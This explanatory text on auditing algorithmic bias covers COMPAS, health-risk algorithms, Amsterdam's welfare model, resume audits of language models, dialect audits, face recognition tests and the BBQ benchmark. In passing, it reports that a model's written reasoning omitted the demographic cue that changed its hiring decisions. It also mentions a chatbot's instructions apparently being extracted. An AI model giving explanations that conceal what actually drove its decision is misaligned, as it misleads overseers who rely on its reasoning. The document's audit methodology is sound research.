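Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They set three conditions:

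- The scores must be calibrated, and a score of 0.7 must mean a 70% probability of reoffending.
- People who will reoffend must have the same average score in each group.
- People who will not reoffend must have the same average score in each group.

Some algebra shows why these conditions conflict. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of people in the group who will reoffend, and y the average score of those who will not. If the scores match the real probabilities, the group's average score equals its base rate, so px + (1 − p)y = p, or y = p(1 − x + y). The second and third conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only if y = 0 and x = 1, which means the tool predicts perfectly who will reoffend.

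So all three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. When base rates are equal, a tool can meet the conditions by giving everyone the same score, but such a tool is useless because it does not distinguish between people. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are close to perfect or base rates are close to equal. The proof applies to scores produced by any method, including a judge's estimates.

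Given these theorems, the unequal error rates that ProPublica found are not in themselves evidence that Northpointe built the tool badly, since any imperfect tool with equal precision would have had them. But the people whom the tool wrongly flagged were still worse off. If courts had jailed every defendant with a higher score and nobody else, then among defendants who would not reoffend, Black defendants would have been about 1.9 times as likely as white defendants to go to jail.

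Chouldechova calculates that if COMPAS kept its precision equal across groups and also matched the false positive rates, it would have to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders. She suggests that it may sometimes be better for a court to give up equal precision, for instance by using a different cut-off for each group. That would narrow the gaps in error rates, but a score of 5 would then have different consequences depending on the defendant's race, which many people would regard as discrimination.

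### An algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

Both sides of the COMPAS dispute accepted the outcome the tool was meant to predict, but an audit in health care found that the problem was the outcome that a tool was built to predict.

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are scarce, so health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used of these algorithms. They worked with a large academic hospital and obtained the scores, medical records and insurance claims of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme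 if they scored above the 97th percentile.

At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

The algorithm did not use race. Its developer had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, assuming that people who need more care cost more. It did this well, and Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. But the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggest several reasons, including worse access to care, lower trust in doctors, and discrimination. An accurate prediction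 of cost therefore understated how ill Black patients were. To find this bias, an auditor would have had to check the algorithm's calibration against health rather than costs.

The researchers estimated the effect of this gap by simulating a programme without it. They repeatedly replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

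People often quote these figures as the result of changing what the algorithm predicts. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, for example, write that a closer measure of need would have produced this increase. But the simulation used patients' actual health, which no algorithm can know in advance. The researchers also trained new models on the hospital's data, and these are a better guide to what a developer could achieve:

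| What the new model predicted | Black share of the highest-risk group |
|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the Black share, which is a large effect but much smaller than the one in the simulation.

Doctors made many of the final decisions about who joined the programme, so the records also showed how they used the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, so the doctors corrected very little of the bias.

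Obermeyer and colleagues had no contact with the developer until they had finished the analysis. The developer then repeated it on its own data from 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores, and this excess fell by 84% when the two teams tried a target that combined health with cost. Few audits have been checked so quickly or produced such a specific remedy. It helped that the researchers could see the algorithm's inputs and target as well as its scores.

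Ragnedda and Ruiu argue from this case that an audit that starts after an institution has chosen what to predict may "certify an unequal policy with impressive technical documentation". They want auditors to ask who chose the target and what alternatives they considered. Hospitals could run more of these audits themselves, since they already have the records, but *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) notes that there is no agreed quantitative method for doing so routinely.

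### Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

Amsterdam tried to find and remove bias in Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, before the model affected anyone. Investigators can demand bank statements or visit applicants' homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city began designing Smart Check in 2019, hoping to investigate fewer people and find more errors.

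The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and previous benefits, and did not use gender, nationality or age. Lighthouse Reports, working with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, later obtained the code. Privacy law prevented the city from releasing applicants' records, so the journalists designed tests, and the city ran them and returned only the totals for each group. These are the results for the first version of the model:

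| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the fourth. The city chose the second measure as its standard because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That measure is also easier to calculate than a false positive rate, because an auditor needs to investigate only the people the model flagged. A false positive rate also requires knowing how many of the others had done nothing wrong.

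The city tested the first version on applications from 2021 and 2022. Staff reinvestigated the ones the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's standard, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city also tested its human caseworkers, which organisations rarely do. The caseworkers were biased in the other direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

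To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among cases that had not, it did the reverse. This weakened the link the model had learned between traits common among non-Western applicants and needing investigation. On the test data, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the gap between parents and other applicants.

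The theorems on these trade-offs rule out equality on every measure at once, but a more accurate model could still narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports overstates the theorems when it calls the trade-offs mathematically guaranteed and compares them to a game of whack-a-mole.

In the summer of 2023 the city ran a three-month pilot in which the model screened all new applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The model also led to more investigations, which were barely more likely to find a problem than those caseworkers had ordered. The city abandoned the project that November.

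Lighthouse Reports could not fully explain the reversal. The model probably flagged too many people for investigation because more than half of its training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. That does not explain why the errors shifted between groups. The pilot revealed a problem that careful testing on older applications had missed.

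The journalists also had to trust the city's figures. They saw no sign of tampering, and the results largely matched internal reports, but the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier analysis. The city's entry for the model in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, illustrates why outside checks are useful. It lists the model as out of use but still describes it as better than staff at choosing cases and fairer on almost all sensitive characteristics.

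Some objections to Smart Check would have applied even if its error rates had been equal across groups. An advisory council that included welfare recipients opposed the project before the pilot. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate.

### Biased outcomes and missing outcomes

Records show how a system affected real people, but the outcomes they contain may be wrong. ProPublica and Northpointe both used arrests to measure reoffending, but many offenders are never arrested. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes.

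Suppose 40% of the people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police arrest three-quarters of the reoffenders in one group and half in the other. The recorded reoffending rates will be 30% and 20%. A tool that predicts arrests accurately will rate the first group as more dangerous, and an audit based on arrests will find it well calibrated. Unequal policing of this kind may explain part of the difference in base rates in Broward County, but the COMPAS data cannot show how much. Amsterdam had a similar problem, because its training data recorded the judgements of caseworkers who may have been harsher on some groups.

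Auditors can reduce this problem by using an outcome less affected by the same bias. Obermeyer and colleagues used blood tests and blood pressure readings as well as diagnoses. Even these measurements exist only for patients who see a doctor, so if Black patients had less access to care, their records probably understated how ill they were.

Other outcomes are missing because of the decision itself, as with rejected job applicants. A defendant in jail, for example, has little opportunity to be arrested again. An audit of the remaining cases can be misleading. Suppose COMPAS rates 100 defendants as high risk, and 60 of them would reoffend if released. A judge detains 40, including 32 who would have reoffended. Of the 60 people released, 28 reoffend, so the tool's precision appears to be 47% rather than 60%. If judges detain one group more readily than another, the audit may find a gap in precision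 that the tool did not cause, or miss one that it did. The surest remedy is to ignore the score for a random sample of people and see what happens, which is easier to justify for job interviews than for the release of defendants.

Even with complete and accurate outcomes, auditors cannot tell from a disparity alone what caused it. ProPublica tried to isolate the role of race by comparing defendants of the same age and sex with similar criminal histories and the same later behaviour. Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score. Chouldechova found that, among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher score were 2.6 times as great for Black defendants as for white ones, and 1.7 times as great after a similar adjustment.

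Age and criminal history explain part of the gap, but the rest is not necessarily an effect of race. COMPAS also uses factors that these comparisons left out, such as education and employment, which may differ between racial groups. Criminal history is also a doubtful control, because it may reflect heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods. An auditor cannot tell from the records alone whether a Black defendant would have received a lower score if he had been white and otherwise the same.

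## Experiments that change one detail of the input

An auditor who can run the system can test whether a detail of the input affects the output. In a matched-input test, the auditor submits two inputs that differ only in that detail, such as the person's name, and compares the outputs. If the outputs differ by more than chance would explain, the detail caused the difference, because everything else was the same.

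The model for these tests is the résumé experiment that Bertrand and Mullainathan published in 2004. They could not send an employer the same résumé under two names without arousing suspicion, so they compared averages across different résumés. AI hiring tools usually handle each application separately, so an auditor can submit the same résumé under two names, which makes the comparison more precise.

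### How to run the test

The auditor first collects base inputs like those the system handles in practice. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) started with 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, including transcripts of video interviews. Auditors can also write the inputs themselves, which is easier but may leave out details that affect real decisions.

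Next, the auditor makes versions of each input that differ only in what signals group membership. Most résumé audits use names. In *Bias in the Tails* (2026), Gaebler and colleagues used 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender, from lists that draw on voter registration and mortgage records. The rest of the application must not contradict the name, so they also changed titles and pronouns, replaced each applicant's college and removed mentions of a husband or wife.

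The system may not read the signal as the auditor intended. Gaebler's team asked the language models to state each applicant's race and gender, and in most cases the answers matched the intended ones more than 90% of the time. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found that models recognised Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions of a résumé almost every time, but identified the white versions as white only 8% of the time and usually answered that they could not tell. Comparisons with the "white" versions in that study are therefore closer to comparisons with applicants of unknown race.

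The auditor then randomises anything else that might favour one version, such as which name from a group's list goes on which résumé. If the system compares several candidates at once, the auditor also randomises their order, because language models tend to favour certain positions. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites an audit of hiring, lending and triage in which Vohra and Ravikiran found that ties and order preferences rivalled the demographic effects they were trying to measure.

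Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a yes one time and a no the next. The auditor can repeat each query and average the answers, or reduce the randomness by setting the model's temperature to zero. Repeating is more informative if the employer will use a higher temperature.

Finally, the auditor analyses the pairs. Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 résumés to a hiring tool, each in a version A and a version B that differ only in the name:

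| | Tool selects B | Tool rejects B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool selects A | 445 | 70 |
| Tool rejects A | 40 | 445 |

McNemar's test uses only the 110 pairs in which the tool treated the two versions differently. If the name made no difference, about half of these pairs would favour each version. The test statistic is

(70 − 40)² / (70 + 40) = 900/110 ≈ 8.2

The p-value is about 0.004. (Some auditors subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives a statistic of 7.6.) An ordinary chi-squared test ignores the pairing. It compares 515 selections in 1,000 with 485 in 1,000 and gives a p-value of about 0.18, which is not significant. Pairing removes the variation between résumés, so a matched-input test can detect much smaller effects than an audit of records with the same number of people.

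The effect in this example is small, with a gap of 3 percentage points and an impact ratio of 0.94, well above the four-fifths threshold. For outputs such as scores or salaries, the auditor instead averages the within-pair differences. Pairs that share a job advertisement are not independent, so the auditor can treat each advertisement as one observation.

Comparing two names does not show whether the system penalises one or rewards the other, so *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) adds a control résumé with no name. Some models rated named résumés lower than the control regardless of which group the name suggested, and others rated them higher. Part of a name's effect may therefore have nothing to do with race or gender.

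### Résumé audits of language models

Two audits from 2024 reached opposite conclusions. In one, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar the texts are. An employer could use such a model to find the résumés closest to a job description. The researchers added names to 554 résumés, compared them with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and selected the closest 10% for each description. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Male names had the advantage in 51.9% and female names in 11.1%. White male names had the advantage over Black male names in every test.

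These percentages show how often a preference was significant, not how large it was. The result also depended on the names used. The researchers had chosen white names about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black names, to reflect population sizes. When they used equally common names, Black names had the advantage in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. The models may therefore have responded partly to how common a name was.

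Gaebler and colleagues instead asked eight language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral to judge applicants directly. They made eight versions of each application, covering four races and two genders, and asked for a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white applicants. In further checks, run only on GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt, moved the jobs to a mostly white district in West Virginia, or told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidelines.

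Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, compared 14 models from 2023 to 2026. For 6,006 real job advertisements, they built 24,024 pairs of identical candidate profiles, one with a distinctively white name and one with a distinctively Black name. Each model had to answer yes or no to a phone interview. They tested gender in the same way on 13 of the models. These are the results for six of them:

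| Model and release date | Answered yes (race test) | White minus Black (points) | Male minus female (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | 25% | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini, July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |
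| GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Only GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favoured white or male candidates. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black candidates, although two of those results would not remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. The other four showed no clear racial difference.

Most of these gaps are small in practical terms. GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap is about as large, in percentage points, as the one Kline, Rose and Walters found in 2022, when they sent about 83,000 applications to large US employers. But the model approved 91% of candidates, so its impact ratio is about 0.98, compared with about 0.67 in the 2004 experiment. An exception is Claude 3 Haiku, which approved few candidates and has a gender gap that gives men an impact ratio of about 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold.

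### Why the results conflict

The kind of system is probably part of the explanation. An embedding model measures similarity, so any word in a résumé, including a name, can shift the result. Developers usually give a language model that makes decisions further training to discourage discriminatory answers, and Gaebler and colleagues suggest that this training may itself introduce biases. Gao and colleagues propose that developers first overcorrected the older bias and later came closer to neutrality.

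That account fits their data, but they had only one model from 2023 and did not examine how any model was trained. Gaebler's team also tested a version of GPT-3.5 from early 2024, which favoured women and minority applicants. Gao's team found the opposite for GPT-3.5-turbo. Either the two versions behave differently, or the result depends on the task as much as on the model.

The prompt affects how much bias an audit finds. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models résumés from information technology workers, along with a warning against bias. (Marks works for Anthropic, which developed one of the models, so this was not strictly a third-party audit.) With a simple prompt, four open models had racial gaps in interview rates of about 2 percentage points or less. When the researchers added a company's name, its location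 and a description of its culture, taken from Meta's careers page, one model's gap rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates.

Three leading commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when given the same description. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, but returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black and female candidates.

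Meta's description mentioned diversity, but removing the phrases about it made little difference. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that wording had a stronger effect in job advertisements. Inclusive language led models to favour non-white candidates, while language about cultural fit led them to favour white ones. An auditor who tested only one advertisement could have found bias in either direction, depending on its wording.

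Findings also depend on what the auditor asks for and what else differs between the versions. GPT-4o-mini approved women slightly more often than men in Gao's test, but estimated higher salaries for men in the audit by Keita and colleagues. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five models, each in two recruiter roles, to estimate a salary. The average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role. However, the versions differed in job descriptions as well as names, titles and pronouns. For example, a male version might describe the candidate as a "technical lead" and a female version as a "people manager".

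To separate these causes, the researchers took 300 of the résumés and paired each description with a line giving a male name, title and pronouns, and with a female version of that line. They tested four models in the same two roles. The male-coded descriptions raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, while the male name line raised it significantly in only four. For GPT-4o-mini, the name line had no significant effect in either role. Much of the apparent effect of gender therefore came from the descriptions. This effect could still harm real women if they describe themselves, or others describe them, in terms that lead to lower estimates.

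### Dialect audits

Chatbot users seldom state their race, but they always write in some dialect. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) sets out five steps for testing whether a chatbot works less well for speakers of some dialects. The auditor chooses a chatbot, collects realistic prompts, rewrites them in several dialects, collects the responses and compares their quality.

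Rewriting the text is difficult because the versions should differ only in dialect. An earlier audit by Hofmann and colleagues used tweets in African American English that online workers had rewritten in standard American English. Harvey and colleagues found that the workers had also made the tweets more formal, and that more than 10% of the originals contained more swear words than the rewritten versions. A model might therefore respond badly to the swearing rather than the dialect. Harvey's team instead used Multi-VALUE, a program that rewrites text using grammatical features linguists have documented in each dialect.

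Researchers tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, with 30 questions based on examples that Amazon had published. They wrote each question in standard American English and five other dialects, at four levels of formality, which made 720 prompts. Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers to prompts in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to those in standard American English, and typing errors made the problem worse.

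Many of the failures came from questions that omitted the verb "to be", as speakers of African American and Singaporean English often do ("This jacket machine washable?"). When a question about a specific product omitted the verb, Rufus answered wrongly in 25 of 36 cases (69%), searching for other products instead. When otherwise identical questions included it, Rufus was wrong in 6 of 108 cases (6%).

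The difference is far too large to be chance, but the prompts are variants of a small set of questions, and a program wrote the dialect versions. The program left many of the Chicano English prompts unchanged, so the audit could hardly detect worse service for that dialect. Harvey and colleagues caution that their results are evidence of bias against text in a dialect, not directly against the people who speak it. The best test would use prompts from real speakers, but recruiting them costs more.

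Querying Rufus by hand was slow, so the team also built a copy from GPT-4o-mini and a set of instructions that someone online claimed to have extracted from Rufus. The copy matched Rufus more than 90% of the time in whether it expressed uncertainty. But it had no access to Amazon's product data, so the team could not use it to test accuracy.

### Tests with artificial accounts

Social media feeds are harder to test because what a platform shows depends on everything the user has done before. An auditor's automated accounts, called sock puppets, must therefore all follow the same rules of behaviour. Older sock puppets ran on simple scripts, so they didn't behave like real people.

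In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to run 1,120 accounts on the platform X for 24 days around the US election of November 2024. They wrote 14 personas, based on census data and a survey of political attitudes, and gave each persona 80 accounts. They randomly assigned each account either a baseline profile or one with a different age, gender or location. The instructions for reacting to posts stayed the same, so any systematic difference between the feeds came from X's response to the profile.

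On average across the personas, these changes had little effect on the content X showed. For individual personas, the effects went in both directions, and about twice as many were statistically significant as chance alone would produce. Roughly half of the significant effects are therefore probably false positives. The audit is good evidence that X responds to these traits for some users, but weaker evidence about how it treats any particular type of user.

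Auditors can use the same design to check compliance with a law. The EU's Digital Services Act forbids platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) ran three pairs of TikTok accounts for ten days, each pair made up of a minor and an adult with the same interests. They collected 7,095 videos, of which 1,346 contained advertising. They found no sign that TikTok matched formal advertisements to the minors' interests. But it did match promotional videos by influencers and brands, which fall outside the law's definition of an advertisement, and this matching was five to eight times as strong as for formal advertisements shown to adults. Three pairs are a small sample even with many videos per account, because the videos in one account's feed are not independent.

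### From the test to real decisions

Comparing inputs that differ in one detail isolates a cause within the test better than records can. Reading a system's explanations can't replace this comparison, because they may leave out the cause. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's race or gender changed, and found that the model's written reasoning never mentioned either.

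But the effect of a name may not be an effect of race or gender, because names can also suggest education, income, citizenship and, since they go in and out of fashion, age. Titles can carry extra information too. In the salary audit by Keita's team, using "Mrs." instead of "Ms." changed GPT-3.5's gender gap by about $450 to $570, perhaps because "Mrs." also signals marriage. Auditors can reduce this problem by using many names for each group and choosing names that are equally common and suggest similar social backgrounds.

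A system can also pass the test and still disadvantage a group. A tool that deleted names before scoring would treat both versions of a résumé identically, but other details could still reveal the applicant's group. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signals from the real applications, the impact ratios barely changed, and a simple statistical model could predict race and gender fairly accurately from what remained. Karvonen and Marks found racial gaps when the only signal was membership of an alumni group at a historically Black or a mostly white college. Auditors therefore also need records of real decisions, which reflect everything in an application.

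The biggest uncertainty is whether the tested prompt resembles real use. In all the résumé audits above, the researchers built their own screening task, and none tested a commercial hiring product as an employer would use it. Gao and colleagues note that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells AI screening software, must face class-action claims of discrimination by race, sex and age. The one-word answers that Gao and colleagues collected from general-purpose models are weak evidence about that software. If a company description can move a gap from 2 points to 11, an auditor should test the deployer's own prompt, job descriptions and settings, and repeat the test whenever any of them changes.

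## Benchmarks and fixed test sets

A benchmark gives every system the same items, so an auditor can compare products from different developers or successive versions of one product. But the items may be very different from the inputs that a particular deployer gives its system.

### How to build a harm benchmark

An auditor who wants to measure how often chatbots insult people because of their religion first has to define the harm. The definition must settle, for example, whether it counts when a chatbot quotes an insult to explain why it is offensive.

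Next, the auditor collects items, in this case prompts. Real conversations are the most realistic source, but they are usually private and few concern religion. Auditors therefore often write prompts by hand, or write templates and have a program fill in the names of different groups. Templates produce thousands of items with little effort, but the items are variations on a few ideas, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated prompts.

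The auditor then prepares the labels. For multiple-choice items, these are the correct answers. For open-ended replies, the auditor writes scoring instructions and has several people apply them to the same sample. If these raters often disagree, the instructions probably define the harm too vaguely. Once the raters mostly agree, people or another language model score every reply.

Finally, the auditor combines the scores. Suppose 900 prompts test for insults and 100 test for threats, and a chatbot fails 1% of the insult prompts and 30% of the threat prompts. Its overall failure rate is 3.9%, and a reader who sees only that figure is unlikely to notice the problem with threats.

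### *Gender Shades* and its re-audit

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) built a new test set for *Gender Shades* because existing ones contained few dark-skinned women, who made up only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, a US government benchmark. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden, and labelled each person's gender from their name, title and appearance. A dermatologist assigned each person one of six skin types, which the researchers grouped into "lighter" and "darker".

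In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through three commercial products that label a face as male or female. These are the error rates:

| Product | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

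These gaps are too large to be due to chance. The test set contained about 271 darker-skinned women, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 29% to 40% for IBM's error rate on them. IBM's product misclassified only one of about 385 lighter-skinned men.

Photo quality was a more serious concern, because portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting. The researchers therefore looked separately at South Africa, whose 437 portraits were consistent and included both skin groups. The pattern held there, and Microsoft's product made mistakes only on darker-skinned women, misclassifying 23.8% of them. Skin colour may still not be the direct cause, since it may correlate with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the products' training data.

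In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) tested newer versions of the three products on the same portraits, along with products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. The three named companies had cut their overall error rates by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points and those for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 points. For darker-skinned women, Amazon's error rate was 31.4% and Kairos's was 22.5%, about as high as the named companies' rates had been in 2017.

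This suggests that naming companies publicly pushed them to act, but the comparison is not an experiment. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos on these portraits in 2017, so they may have improved too. The portraits were also public by then, and a company could have tuned its product to those particular faces. Microsoft, at least, seems to have gone further by balancing its training data, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026), which should also help with new faces.

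### NIST's face recognition tests

*Gender Shades* tested products that only guessed gender, though people often cite it as a study of face recognition. Face recognition software decides whether two photographs show the same person. Developers submit their face recognition algorithms to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, which tests them on photographs it keeps secret.

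In one-to-one matching, face recognition software compares two photographs, as at a passport gate. In one-to-many matching, it compares one photograph with a collection, as when police search for a suspect among mugshots. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. A false negative at a passport gate usually causes a delay, while a false positive in a police search can make an innocent person a suspect.

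NIST published its main study of demographic differences in face recognition in December 2019. It covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers and used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people from government records. In one-to-one matching, false positives were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. Differences in false negatives were much smaller, often less than threefold. Some algorithms developed in Asia had no large gap between Asian and white faces. Differences in training data could explain that, but the study did not test causes.

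In one-to-many searches of 1.6 million mugshots, false positives were more common for African American women. Some algorithms did not have this gap, and they were among the most accurate.

These gaps arise partly because a system normally uses one threshold for everybody. The software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score is high enough. If an algorithm tends to give higher scores to photographs of two different West African women than to photographs of two different Polish men, it will wrongly match the women more often. In the current tests described in *FRTE Demographics*, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that the algorithm wrongly matches 3 in every 100,000 pairs overall, then compares the rates of wrong matches for groups defined by age, sex and region of birth.

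The Federation of American Scientists analysed the results from March 2025. Among the ten best algorithms, false positives were on average about 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times as common for women as for men, and 2.9 times as common for people over 65 as for people aged 20 to 35. The most accurate algorithm wrongly matched about 1 in 50 pairs of West African women over 65, a rate more than 300 times that for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. Ratios for such narrow groups are less reliable.

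For one-to-many searches, the make-up of the collection matters too. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, gives an example in which an algorithm produced false positives about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as often for West African women. But the collection contained 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and only 10,675 West African women. If false positives come only from people of the same group and rise in proportion to their number, the rate per comparison was about 60 times the Eastern European rate for East Asian women and about 50 times for West African women. The two groups were therefore almost equally badly served. (This is only a rough guide, because some algorithms do not search by making separate comparisons.)

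Overall accuracy has improved greatly, but the ratios have not consistently fallen. The Federation of American Scientists examined eight companies that had each submitted at least four versions. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing had reduced the gaps by region, sex and age, while SenseTime's had grown and the others had mixed results. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that disparities persist in NIST's results from September 2026. The progress at three companies suggests that developers can reduce the gaps if they try.

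NIST's tests use country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity, so differences in cameras and record-keeping between countries can distort the results. For example, if two photographs of one person are filed under different names, a correct match counts as a false positive. The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company told the Federation that the racial gap in practice is a factor of about 1.5. That figure comes from an interested party, and nobody has a large, well-labelled set of real surveillance images to check it against.

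Surveillance images are harder to match than the portraits NIST uses for these comparisons. NIST's Patrick Grother (2026) showed in *Face Recognition* that an algorithm can give two different people a high similarity score when one image is only 32 by 24 pixels. Poor images have contributed to wrongful arrests, of which the Federation counted at least nine documented US cases by March 2026. In one, police arrested Christopher Gatlin after a search with a grainy picture of a partly covered face, and he spent 17 months in jail. The police also steered the victim towards identifying him, which no test of an algorithm would reveal.

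Results also depend on the user's settings. The American Civil Liberties Union found that Amazon's software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots, and a disproportionate number of them were people of colour. Amazon replied that the group had used the default threshold of 80%, whereas its documentation recommended 99% for police work. The dispute is a good reason to test a product at both its default setting and the one its developer recommends.

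### BBQ, a bias benchmark for language models

BBQ is a widely used test of whether language models rely on stereotypes. Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2022) built its 58,492 multiple-choice items from handwritten templates covering nine traits, including age, race, religion and disability. Each template produces items in four versions, as in this invented example:

| Passage | Question | Correct answer |
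|---|---|---|
| A man and his grandson were trying to order a taxi by phone app. | Who was bad with the app? | Cannot tell |
| The same | Who was good with the app? | Cannot tell |
| The same, plus: "The boy kept pressing the wrong button, so his grandfather took over and ordered it." | Who was bad with the app? | The grandson |
| The same, with the extra sentence | Who was good with the app? | The grandfather |

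A model that answers "the grandfather" to the first question has probably used a stereotype about old people. The second question helps to rule out the possibility that the model just tends to name the grandfather, whatever the question. The longer passage tests whether the model follows clear evidence against the stereotype. In other items, the evidence fits the stereotype.

For the short passages, the auditor combines how often the model guesses with how often its guesses follow the stereotype. Suppose a model correctly answers "cannot tell" to 900 of 1,000 such questions, and 80 of its other 100 answers fit the stereotype. The bias score is

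(2 × 80/100 − 1) × (1 − 900/1,000) = 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06

A score of 0 means the model has no overall lean, and 1 means it always follows the stereotype. A model could score 0 by answering "cannot tell" to every question, so the auditor must also check its accuracy on the longer passages.

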